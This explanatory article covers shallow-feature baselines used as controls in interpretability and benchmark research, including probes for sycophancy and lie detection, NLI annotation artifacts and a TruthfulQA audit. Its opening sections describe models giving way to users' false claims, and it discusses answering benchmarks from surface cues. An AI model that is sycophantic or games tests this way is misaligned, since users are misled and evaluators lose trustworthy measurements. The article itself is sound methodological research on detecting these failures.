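# Shallow-feature baselines as controls in alignment research

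## What a shallow-feature baseline is

A shallow-feature baseline is a predictor that uses only surface properties of a text, such as its words, length, layout, or an item's position in a list. Researchers run it as a control alongside a more ambitious method. Alignment research often has to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as whether a language model is lying or whether its internal state carries any sign that its answer is wrong. When a classifier predicts such a property well, the baseline helps researchers check whether it has detected the property itself. If a word count does nearly as well on the same examples, surface features may explain the classifier's high score.

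In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with a user at the expense of the truth. In each conversation, a user makes a false claim, the assistant corrects it, and the user pushes back with one of ten stock phrases. Two models, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote the next reply, and GPT-5 labelled each conversation by whether the assistant gave way or held firm. The researchers then trained a probe on 500 conversations of each kind. A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes at each layer as it processes a text.

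The probe reached an AUROC of 0.98 for Gemma. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example (here, a reply that gives way) above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One cannot tell from the score which features the probe used.

Length is unlikely to explain the 0.98, because the team trimmed the data until both classes had the same mean length. Vocabulary could explain it, since their definition requires the model to accept the user's claim *explicitly*, and English has a limited number of ways to do that. GPT-5-mini also cut each reply down to the part that best showed its class, which probably concentrated the words that distinguish the classes. We can't tell from the 0.98 alone whether the probe reads vocabulary or something more interesting, but comparing it with a classifier that sees only the words can help. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*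 (2026) reports a comparison of this kind on toxic text. A method that reads activations reached an AUROC of 0.95 with one language model and 0.93 with another, while a classifier that saw only words and two-word sequences reached 0.90. The margin over baseline (the method's score minus that of the strongest shallow baseline on the same data) was therefore small. For sentiment it was 0.13, which leaves much more for something other than vocabulary to explain.

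A shallow-feature baseline tests whether surface cues alone can account for a result offered as evidence of a deep property. Suppose a probe for sycophancy scores 0.98, and someone offers this as evidence that the model represents its own sycophancy. The score might also be explained by surface cues, such as the agreement and apology in replies that give in to the user. The baseline is a predictor with access only to those cues. If it matches the probe's score, the score no longer favours the deep explanation, which then needs other evidence. If it falls well short, those cues alone don't explain the score, though subtler surface cues still might.

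Comparing a shallow-feature baseline with a probe assumes that both get the same data. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), a study of the operations that make up a model's written reasoning, gave its text classifiers the same question split, class balance and labels as its probes. The probes did better overall, but one operation, breaking a problem into parts, was slightly easier to detect from the words because models introduce it with stock phrases.

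Researchers use shallow-feature baselines to look for artifacts and confounds. An artifact is a regularity in a dataset that predicts the label but is not what the dataset is meant to measure. A confound is a property that varies with the property of interest, so either could explain a result. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, describe a clear example of a confound in their own data. True answers came from a model under its default instructions and false ones from the same model playing, for instance, a flat-earther, so the instructions alone predict the label perfectly. To remove the confound, they built a second version of the data in which both kinds of answer were given under the same instructions.

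### From word counts to a score

A bag-of-words representation of four replies to a user's false claim is a table with one row per reply and one column per word. Each entry is the number of times that word appears in that reply, and the table does not record word order.

| Reply | Label | you | are | right | wrong | sorry | no | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You are right. | gives way | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.65 |
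| Sorry, you are right. | gives way | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| You are wrong. | holds firm | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| No, you are wrong. | holds firm | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.29 |
| *Weight* | | 0 | 0 | +0.63 | −0.63 | +0.29 | −0.29 | |

Logistic regression assigns each word a weight *w*, multiplies it by the word's count *x*, and adds up the products together with a constant *b*:

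z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

It then converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1 with p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Training searches for weights that make the true labels as probable as possible while penalizing large weights. With the common penalty of half the sum of the squared weights, training on the four replies gives the weights in the bottom row of the table and sets *b* to zero. "Sorry, you are right" scores 0.63 + 0.29 = 0.92, so the probability that the reply gives way is about 0.71. "You" and "are" occur in every reply, so their weights are zero.

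The baseline's weaknesses are as easy to see. "You are not right" scores 0.65, which classifies it as a reply that gives way, because "not" never occurred in training. "I was right, you are wrong" and "I was wrong, you are right" contain the same six words, so they get the same score, exactly 0.5.

An n-gram classifier repairs some of this. An n-gram is a sequence of *n* adjacent words or characters, and with two-word sequences as extra columns "are right" and "are wrong" become separate features, which is enough to tell the last two sentences apart. TF-IDF keeps the single words but changes the counts, so that a word counts for less the more texts contain it. In the basic version the classifier multiplies each count by the logarithm of the number of texts divided by the number that contain the word. "You" is in four texts of four and drops to log 1 = 0, "right" is in two and gets log 2 ≈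 0.69, "sorry" is in one and gets log 4 ≈ 1.39. (Software packages usually smooth the formula so that no word vanishes entirely.)

*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a widely used collection of fake news, gives three reasons for pairing TF-IDF with a linear classifier, even though much better text classifiers exist. Each word has one weight that a person can read. The same data and random seed give the same result every time. The classifier also has little capacity, so if it already comes close to a perfect score, researchers cannot attribute high scores on that benchmark to sophisticated inference.

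A logistic-regression probe uses the same two formulas with activations in place of word counts. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) took the activations of Qwen3-1.7B at the last position of a question, before the model had produced any of its answer. Kazei compressed the 2,048 numbers at each layer to 16 and fed them to a logistic regression. This probe can be compared fairly directly with a bag-of-words classifier, since the two differ mainly in their inputs.

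### Majority, length and partial input

The weakest baseline is the majority class, which always guesses the most common label. It is needed because accuracy is misleading when one label dominates. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the labels of 14 benchmarks from six surface features of the answers, including length and negation. On two benchmarks, their accuracy was high but only matched the majority guess. They therefore used AUROC as their main measure, since a constant guess scores 0.5 however imbalanced the labels are.

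A length-only baseline is a predictor that uses only the length of a text. In the toy set, the two replies that give way are three and four words long, and so are the two that hold firm. Of the four pairs of one positive and one negative, length ranks one correctly, ranks one wrongly and ties on two. Counting each tie as half correct gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Lengths are seldom so evenly balanced in real data. In HaluEval, a benchmark of accurate and hallucinated answers, Namjoo and colleagues found that hallucinated answers averaged 11.2 words and accurate ones 2.3.

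Length also serves as a control for reward models. A reward model is a network that assigns a response a single number, *r*, for how good it is. Developers train it on pairs of responses that people have compared, then train a language model to produce responses that score highly. They usually assume that people prefer response A to response B with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))). A length-only reward replaces *r* with the word count, so the longer response always scores higher. The share of human choices that match this ranking measures how much of the preference data length could account for.

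Partial-input baselines are limited in a different way. The classifier can be arbitrarily powerful, but the experimenter withholds part of the input that the task is supposed to require, such as the question in a question-answering test. A good score then means that the classifier can predict the answer from the rest of the input, whether from single words or from much less superficial patterns.

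### The hypothesis-only classifiers of 2018

The best-known early examples come from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails a second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. The hypothesis alone should not reveal the answer. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained and tested a classifier on hypotheses alone. They used fastText, an off-the-shelf tool that represents a text by its words and two-word sequences. On SNLI, the Stanford inference dataset, the classifier got 67.0% right, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common class. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a successor with more varied sources, it got 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35%.

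This happened because crowd workers, who received a premise and had to write one sentence for each label, found quick ways to do it. To contradict a premise, they used "nobody", "no" or "never", or wrote that somebody was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. For an entailed sentence, they used a more general word, such as "animal" for "dog". Neutral sentences tended to be longer, because workers added a purpose or a detail that the premise didn't mention. Some of these habits may come from the instructions, whose single worked example turned two dogs in a field into animals outdoors.

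In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran much the same test in parallel on ten datasets, using a recurrent neural network instead of a word counter. Their model beat the majority-class guess on six datasets, including SNLI, where it scored 69.0%, and did no better than that guess on the other four. On one of the six, which other researchers had converted automatically from linguistic annotations, it scored 86.6%, above the best published result of 80.6%.

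The idea predates both groups. Poliak and colleagues point to a 2009 bag-of-words test of earlier inference datasets, and to a story-completion task on which a linear classifier of writing style set the record in 2017 without using the story. The 2018 papers tested the idea more broadly, named the problem ("annotation artifacts"), and recommended that anyone who publishes such a dataset report the baseline with it.

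### What a baseline can be evidence about

People use baselines in arguments about three different claims, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

A successful baseline directly supports the claim that a dataset contains a cue. The 67% on SNLI would not have been possible if hypotheses carried no information about their labels. The score doesn't identify the cue, which is why Gururangan and colleagues went on to count words by label. Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020) also warn in *Beyond Leaderboards*, a survey of such methods, that a partial-input score near chance does not guarantee that the data is free of cues.

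Showing that a model *uses* the cue also requires an experiment on the model. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got right (easy) and wrong (hard). The best of three full inference models scored 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part, and they concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The result is suggestive, but the hard examples may well be harder for other reasons too.

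Later evidence is more mixed. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) tested models that had been trained on whole MultiNLI pairs, removing the premise only at test time. The accuracy of RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer, fell to 35.2%, no better than always guessing the most common label. A word-counting model trained on hypotheses gets 53.9% on the same benchmark, so the hypotheses do contain cues to the label, but RoBERTa apparently did not fall back on them.

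Testing a model with half its input removed gives results that are hard to interpret. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) explain that such an input is unlike anything the model saw in training, which may itself change the model's behaviour. They instead replaced the premise with one from a random other example. The new premise is almost always unrelated to the hypothesis, so a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should change its answer. If it doesn't, it is probably relying on the hypothesis. Across ten datasets and four tasks, they found that reliance on partial input depended mainly on the dataset. They argue that a hypothesis-only score can't establish whether a model relies on partial input, because the score comes from a different model than the one being tested.

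Most work with probes aims to support a third claim, that a model's internal representation holds something more than the cue. The evidence for this claim is the probe's margin over the baseline. Kazei counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats the strongest of several text baselines by more than the noise between test folds. *Structured but Silent* (2026) reports a convincing margin for probes of the capabilities that a user's request calls for. On ordinary requests, the probe got 94.0% right and the best text baseline got 86.0%. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, the probe fell to 60.5%, so surface cues clearly affected it, but the best text baseline fell further, to 38.6%.

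Kazei notes that whether the model uses the information is another separate question. Baez and colleagues studied it by steering. They added a vector to the model's activations as it ran and recorded how often it then gave in to the user. The rate changed in both of their models. The effect was weaker and less consistent for false facts in Llama, which they took as a possible sign of spurious features in their dataset.

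## What a baseline's success or failure implies

A full model may not rely on a cue even when a partial-input baseline scores high using it, and the data may still contain exploitable cues when the baseline scores at chance. Researchers have studied both possibilities with experiments and constructed datasets.

### When the baseline succeeds

In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether a model trained on full inputs ignores the premise when the hypothesis alone often predicts the label. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on SNLI twice, once on hypotheses alone (70% correct) and once on premise-hypothesis pairs (91%). They then took test examples that a shallow model (either the hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a classifier of short word sequences) had labeled correctly, and rewrote only the premise by hand so that the correct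 label changed. For a hypothesis about a little girl riding her ox in a desert, they moved the premise from a lush green field to the Sahara, which changed the label from contradiction to entailment.

A model that relied only on the hypothesis would repeat its old answer, which is now wrong. The full-input RoBERTa mostly changed its answer. For five of the six possible label changes, it got between 76% and 90% of the rewritten examples right. Srikanth and Rudinger describe accuracy as consistently above 70%, but it was 42% for changes from neutral to entailment. The word-sequence classifier got 16%, so the rewriting had not just added new lexical cues. To explain the result, Srikanth and Rudinger imagine a person who has to learn the task from hypotheses alone. That person would have to learn shortcuts, but might well learn the task properly if given the premises too. A strong partial-input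 score therefore shows only that a full model might be ignoring the context, and they call such baselines "agnostic warning signs".

The later attentiveness test by Elazar and colleagues, which swaps in a premise from a random other example, was less reassuring. Models fine-tuned on MultiNLI changed their answer in only 47% to 82% of the cases where they should have, while models fine-tuned on SQuAD2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, did so in at least 97%. Cue strength doesn't explain the difference, because the models trained on data with stronger cues were more attentive. Partial-input models beat the majority guess by 20 to 30 points on MultiNLI and by 32 to 71 points on the reading-comprehension datasets. A small margin was more informative, since nearly all full models were attentive where the partial-input model gained less than ten points.

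Accuracy on the ordinary test set doesn't show whether a model uses its whole input either. Elazar and colleagues retrained one model, T5-large, after adding mismatched pairs labeled "neutral" to the training data. Its attentiveness rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its accuracy on MultiNLI stayed at 89.3%.

These two studies used different data, so they conflict less than they appear to. Elazar and colleagues had to leave out SNLI because its sentences come from image captions, and two random captions often seem to describe the same person. As a result, "neutral" was the right label for only 70% of the mismatched pairs they checked. A model that merely counted the words shared by premise and hypothesis would pass their test, since random pairs share few.

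Multiple-choice tests raise the same issue, since language models often find the right answer from the choices alone. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built a set of 820 questions to detect models that rely on the choices alone. None of the 12 language models they tested showed this reliance when also given the question.

A successful partial-input model may also not have found anything shallow. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, gives the example of a question whose answer choices are a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model that sees only the choices might pick the can because it is the only drink, or it might notice that the other three don't degrade, infer that the question is about recycling, and answer that. The toolkit counts success without the question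 as a shortcut only if the inferred question doesn't match the real one. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found both kinds of strategy, including factual recall and elimination, in the written reasoning of 12 models. A word counter can't do any of this, so its success is better evidence of a superficial cue than a large model's success with partial input.

### When the baseline fails

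In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) constructed a dataset that gives its labels away and that no partial-input baseline can catch. They added one meaningless code word to each premise (A, C or E) and one to each hypothesis (B, D or F). The combination determines the label:

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
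| **Premise has A** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **Premise has C** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| **Premise has E** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each label occurs once in every row and once in every column. Knowing only the premise's code word, or only the hypothesis's, therefore leaves all three labels equally likely, but the two words together determine the label. In the purest version, these nine combinations are the whole dataset, for both training and testing. A premise-only or hypothesis-only classifier stays at 33% accuracy however powerful it is, while a full-input model can reach 100% without learning anything about inference.

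A bag-of-words classifier over the whole input fails here too. Every code word occurs equally often with every label, so training leaves all the classifier's weights at zero. It would need a feature for two words both being present, and bigrams don't provide one because the two code words are in different sentences. So a researcher could run all the usual baselines, find that every one performs at chance, and still have a dataset that a model can solve with a nine-entry lookup table.

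A dataset could easily end up, by accident, with labels that depend on a combination of features when no single feature predicts them. For example, a lie-detection dataset might use two question templates, where the false answer is always "yes" under one template and "no" under the other. If the templates and labels are balanced, a classifier that sees only the answers scores at chance, and so does one that sees only the questions. A probe on a model that has processed both could still do very well.

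Feng and colleagues also found a milder case in SNLI itself. Their BERT-based classifier got 88.3% right with the full input and 70.1% with the hypothesis alone. Adding only the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised accuracy to 74.6%, equivalent to solving 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only version had missed. For instance, the noun "camera" helped the classifier label "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction, and the most similar training examples included children smiling at cameras. Feng and colleagues regard this as an artifact because a lone noun looks useless to a human reader. That seems a little hasty, since people do tend to smile for photographs and the classifier may have learned something true about the world, although it still hasn't compared two sentences.

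A baseline's failure rules out only one kind of cue, and only in a form that its classifier could learn from the amount of data used. Feng and colleagues compare running a baseline to hypothesis testing, because the researcher proposes one way to cheat and checks whether it works. Nobody can list every way to cheat, since a complete list would amount to a set of rules for solving the task.

### Random labels as a control for the probe

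A probe can also mislead, regardless of cues in the text, because it is a trained classifier. A flexible probe may learn the task from its training examples instead of reading the answer off the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes received the vector that ELMo, a 2018 language model, computes for a word in its sentence. From this vector, they predicted which of 45 part-of-speech tags the word had. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might get tag 17 in every sentence. Because the tags are random, a probe can do well only if it recognizes each word and memorizes its tag.

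Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorize nearly any assignment of tags to words, so its extra 0.1 point is poor evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech nonlinearly. Selectivity also changes the comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe uses this.

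*Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) disputes the assumption behind control tasks that only the probe can learn random tags. If that were true, accuracy on those tags should not depend much on the language model. But when the paper replaced a trained GPT-2 with a copy whose parameters had been reset at random, a linear probe's accuracy on the control task fell from 48.8% to 35.8%, and that of a probe with a hidden layer fell from 69.6% to 45.7%. The paper's own method, which trains a prefix that prompts GPT-2 to output the tag, fell from 74.5% to 7.7%. Prompting had the worst selectivity of the three methods. Yet with the randomized model, it barely beat guessing the most common tag on the *real* task, while the two probes scored 39% and 48%, which suggests that prompting learns the least on its own.

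This is a good objection to treating selectivity as a property of the probe alone. The tags are random, but the probe can only learn them if the activations identify the word. Hewitt and Liang's own explanation of the difference between ELMo's layers depends on this. Selectivity is better understood as a joint measure of the probe and the activations, which makes it hard to compare across methods that use the activations in different ways.

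Selectivity also cannot replace a text baseline. It measures whether the probe could have memorized an arbitrary link between words and labels, whereas a bag-of-words classifier measures whether words predict the actual labels. A linear probe for sycophancy may be highly selective, because it does badly on random labels, and still get its whole score from the word "sorry", which is easy to pick up from activations. A word count would expose this. Conversely, a large probe with poor selectivity may beat every text baseline. The control task also depends on repetition between training and test, which words provide. If every text in a dataset is unique and gets its own random label, no probe can beat chance on new texts, so the control is uninformative. The random labels must instead be assigned to some unit that recurs, such as a topic or a prompt template.

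### Information that a predictor can use

In Shannon's information theory, the information that X carries about a label Y is how much an observer with unlimited computing power could reduce their uncertainty about Y by seeing X. No processing of X can increase this information. A language model's activations are computed from its input text, so by this standard they never contain more information about a label than the text does. A probe's margin over a text classifier would then be meaningless as evidence that activations contain "more than the text".

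Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give a definition that fits the practice better in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They fix a set V of permitted predictors, such as all logistic regressions. A predictor f takes an input x and returns a probability for each label, and f\[x\](y) is the probability it gives to the true label y. The remaining uncertainty is the smallest average surprise that any permitted predictor can achieve:

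H_V(Y | X) = minimum over f in V of the average of −log₂ f\[x\](y)

(Strictly it is an infimum, since the best value may only be approached.) Usable information is the reduction in that uncertainty compared with having no input, written ∅:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, this equals Shannon's quantity. With a smaller V, processing can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of encryption. An encrypted message and its plain text carry the same Shannon information about the topic, but an ordinary text classifier can extract almost none of it from the encrypted version. Decryption makes that information usable without adding any. A language model may do something similar when it turns a sentence into activations from which a linear probe can read a property.

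Write B for the baseline's features and φ for the activations. The usual margin over baseline is then

margin = performance(φ) − performance(B)

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out a flaw in this in *Conditional probing*. Imagine activations that encode the part of speech only for words whose identity leaves it open, such as "run". Most words are not ambiguous, so a probe on these activations would score below a classifier that knows only the word, and the margin would be negative. Yet the activations contain exactly what the baseline lacks. Their remedy is to give the baseline's features to both predictors:

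conditional performance = performance(\[B; φ\]) − performance(\[B; 0\])

The brackets mean that the probe receives both sets of numbers side by side, and the zeros stand in for the missing activations. If performance is the negative of the average surprise, the difference estimates conditional usable information:

I_V(φ → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, φ)

For ELMo, the choice of measure made a difference for parts of speech but hardly any for sentiment. With the word's context-free vector as the baseline, the ordinary margin for parts of speech fell from 0.20 bits in the first layer to 0.16 in the second, while the conditional measure fell only from 0.22 to 0.20. Much of the second layer's apparent loss was information that the word itself already supplied.

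All these quantities depend on V, the family of permitted predictors. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) shows that two representations may differ for a rigid family of predictors but be equivalent for a more expressive one. The same holds for text and activations. If the researcher conditions on the whole text and permits ever more powerful predictors, the conditional information approaches zero, because a strong enough predictor could recompute the activations from the text. A claim that activations add 0.2 bits is therefore incomplete without the baseline's features and the permitted predictors.

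### Equal accuracy without redundancy

A probe may not have rediscovered a word cue even if it scores the same as a word classifier and combining the two inputs doesn't improve accuracy. Suppose a label is true half the time, and a word cue and a signal in the model's activations each match it in 80% of cases, with errors that are independent given the label. The word classifier and a probe that reads the activation signal each score 80%, so the probe's margin over the word classifier is zero. A classifier with both inputs also scores 80%.

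The cue and the signal are both right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and both wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. They disagree in the other 32%.

| | Share of cases | Chance that the best guess is right | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue and signal agree | 68% | 64/68 = 94.1% | 0.323 bits |
| Cue and signal disagree | 32% | 50% | 1 bit |

The combined accuracy is 0.68 × 0.941 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.80. The signal never gives a reason to overrule the cue, since the worst it can do is produce a tie, and accuracy registers only changes in the best guess. What the signal does change is the confidence that a guess deserves. With the cue alone, every guess has an 80% chance of being right, which leaves

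−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.722 bits

of uncertainty. With both it is 0.68 × 0.323 + 0.32 × 1 = 0.539 bits. The signal therefore adds about 0.18 bits to the cue. Logistic regression can make full use of this: each source multiplies the odds by four, so agreement gives odds of 16 to 1, or 94.1%.

Now suppose instead that the signal is a copy of the cue, so it adds nothing. The word classifier, the probe and the combination again all score 80%, so accuracy doesn't distinguish this case from the previous one. The AUROC of the combined classifier does, since it is about 0.90 with independent errors and 0.80 with a copy. Comparing the AUROCs of the separate classifiers would not help, because each is 0.80 in both cases.

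The difference could matter if a developer sends a case to human review only when a detector is at least 90% confident. The word cue alone would never trigger a review, but agreement between the cue and the signal would.

### A margin over word counts

The opposite mistake is to treat a margin over bag-of-words as proof of something deep. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) shows how large such a margin can be with four phrases. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so a bag-of-words classifier gives every word a weight of zero and guesses. A classifier of two-word sequences gets all four phrases right by memorizing them, which raises the usable information from zero bits to one.

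A probe on a language model's activations would probably get all four right as well, scoring fifty points above the bag-of-words baseline. That margin would fit equally well with a model that understands negation or one whose activations simply record adjacent words. Testing on new phrases can distinguish the two explanations. A classifier that has learned "very good" as a positive sequence gets "not very good" wrong, and it has no basis for classifying "good" alone.

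Conditional probing has the same limitation. A positive result shows that the activations supply usable information that the baseline B does not, but that information may still be a surface feature of the text. For example, if B contains only word counts, the activations can produce a positive result by encoding word order.

SWAG is a multiple-choice dataset whose wrong answers were selected because they fooled a group of partial-input and heuristic classifiers. Early models scored about 59%, but BERT soon reached 86%. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that filtering against weak classifiers yields data just hard enough to fool those classifiers. BERT may also have been better at the task itself, and its score alone isn't enough to determine how much each factor contributed.

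### Whether every predictive word is suspect

So far, "artifact" has meant a regularity that the dataset was not supposed to measure. That leaves someone to decide which regularities those are. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) propose a sweeping answer in *Competency Problems*: in a test of language understanding, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. They call a task a competency problem if each label is equally likely given any single feature. For two labels, this means

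p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature xᵢ

In film reviews, the word "amazing" predicts praise, but a competent reader knows that it can occur in a negated or sarcastic sentence and would not judge a review by that word alone. The correlation reflects how often reviewers use the word in each way. A system that relies on this correlation may classify reviews well, but its score is weak evidence that it understands how words combine.

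They also explain why such correlations are so hard to avoid. Suppose that a writer thinks of examples from a perfectly balanced distribution but discards a fraction r of those in which "amazing" would go with a negative label. For every positive example with the word, 1 − r negative ones survive, so

p(positive | "amazing") = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

With r = 0.2 the result is 0.556. More data from the same writers doesn't bring it back to 0.5 and only makes the deviation easier to detect. Gardner and colleagues measure it with a standard test statistic, in which p̂ is the observed share, p₀ the expected share and n the number of occurrences:

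z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

A share of 0.556 gives z ≈ 1.1 for a word that occurs 100 times, which could easily be chance, and z ≈ 11 for one that occurs 10,000 times. In SNLI, a very large number of words have z-scores above a strict threshold, including "nobody" and even ordinary words like "for" and "to", which lean slightly towards the neutral label.

Models learn some of the associations between single words and labels. Gardner and colleagues fed single words to a model fine-tuned on SNLI and compared the 50 words most strongly associated with each label with the 50 least associated. On average, the model assigned the label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the most associated words. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not reflect how the model treats the same words in a sentence.

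In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) argues that correlation is the wrong test because it doesn't show whether changing a feature would change the label. "Pizza" may predict a positive review because reviewers like pizza, but replacing it with "sushi" would leave the sentiment unchanged. Conversely, suppose that "was" and "wasn't" are equally common in positive and negative reviews, and so are "great" and "disappointing". No single word then predicts the label, yet changing any one of them flips the sentiment. If negation is even slightly rarer than plain statement, some of these words become predictive without anyone being biased. Eisenstein concludes that identifying harmful correlations requires knowledge of the task, and that the ones to remove are those with features on which the label does not causally depend.

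Joshi, Pan and He (2022) use two probabilities to make a related distinction in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*. The probability of necessity is the chance that an example's label would change if the feature were replaced. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would change that label to the first example's. Both probabilities are low for the name of a film's director, and a model should ignore it. The word "not" in "The differential will not grow" is necessary but not sufficient, so even an ideal model must use it along with the rest of the sentence.

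Schwartz and Stanovsky argue against balancing datasets to remove correlations between words and labels. If single words are suspect because context can reverse their meaning, then so are pairs of words such as "very good", which "not" can reverse. By the same reasoning, dataset builders must balance longer and longer combinations, and once they have balanced every combination up to the length of the longest text, there is nothing left to learn. They also think that some of these correlations are worth learning. For example, people who hear that somebody received a gift assume, usually correctly, that the recipient was pleased.

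These objections seem decisive against treating every predictive word as a flaw in the data. Gardner and colleagues' standard is still useful for the narrower purpose of testing whether a system can do without such words. Both points apply to the sycophancy data with which this subject began. The phrase "You are right" predicts that a reply gives in to the user, largely because saying it is one way of giving in. If a bag-of-words classifier succeeds by using the phrase, that shows a probe could reach the same score without representing anything about sycophancy beyond the words of the reply, but it doesn't show that the dataset is faulty.

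## Answering benchmark questions from surface cues

To audit a benchmark, researchers count how many questions a predictor answers correctly despite lacking the means to do the task. In *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) audited 19 multiple-choice benchmarks of causal, moral, legal, spatial and other kinds of reasoning. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but took its cues from the people around it. Within each benchmark, every question had the same possible answers, such as "true" and "false". A logistic regression on the prompt's words and two-word sequences could therefore learn which words go with which answer, even though it cannot reason.

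They measured success with Cohen's κ, which discounts the accuracy that guessing would give:

κ = (accuracy − chance accuracy) / (1 − chance accuracy)

When chance accuracy is 50%, a κ of 0.2 means the classifier gets 60% right, and a κ of 0.6 means 80%. κ exceeded 0.2 on nine of the 19 benchmarks. It exceeded 0.6 on Corporate Lobbying, a legal task, and on SpaceNLI, which tests inferences about where things are. On some of the others it was close to zero or negative. Raw word counts generally did better than TF-IDF, perhaps because the words that predict the label are common. Language models scored about as well on the unpredictable benchmarks as on the predictable ones, so the predictable benchmarks were not simply easier.

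Labels can be predictable from a cue without language models using it, so the team also split each test set into questions the classifier got right and questions it got wrong. They compared the accuracy of language models from 11 developers on the two parts, using the nine predictable benchmarks. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and Writer did somewhat better on the questions the classifier also got right. After correction for multiple tests, the p-values were 0.059 for OpenAI and Meta and 0.089 for Mistral and Writer, which Pacchiardi and colleagues call moderate evidence. The p-values for Google and Cohere were above 0.5, but the study included only two models from each.

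As they acknowledge, the questions the classifier gets right may just be easier. A model that leans towards the more common answer would probably show the same pattern, because word classifiers tend to get common labels right. The result is therefore only weak evidence that models use word cues.

### TruthfulQA with the question hidden

TruthfulQA, introduced in 2021, is a set of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. Researchers often use it to measure whether a model is truthful. In its original multiple-choice version, the correct answer appears among four or five false ones. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could find many of the correct answers without the question. (TurnTrout is the pen name of Alex Turner, who worked on the analysis with Mark Kurzeja.)

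The tree uses two rules. One eliminates any option that implies another option. For a question about turning water into wine, one option is that Jesus did it and another is that it is possible. If Jesus did it, it is possible, so both options would be correct. Only one can be, so the option about Jesus must be wrong. The other rule picks the odd one out. For a question about what happens if you stare at your own reflection in a lake, five options are that you will drown, fall in, die or fall in love, and one is that nothing happens. The tree applies each rule separately and guesses at random from the smaller set of remaining options.

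Turner labelled 256 questions by hand to work out how well these strategies would do:

| Strategy, with the question hidden | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess at random | 22.4% |
| Eliminate options that imply another, then guess | 57.1% |
| Always pick the odd one out | 73% |
| Decision tree, in theory | 79.6% |
| Decision tree, with Gemini 1.5 Pro applying the rules | 66.6% |

GPT-4 scored 60% at its release when shown the questions, and the best result by November 2024 was 80.8%. At least one of the two rules worked on all but 37 of the 256 questions. The rules' score of 79.6% may be slightly too high, because the labels for the elimination rule contained a logical error.

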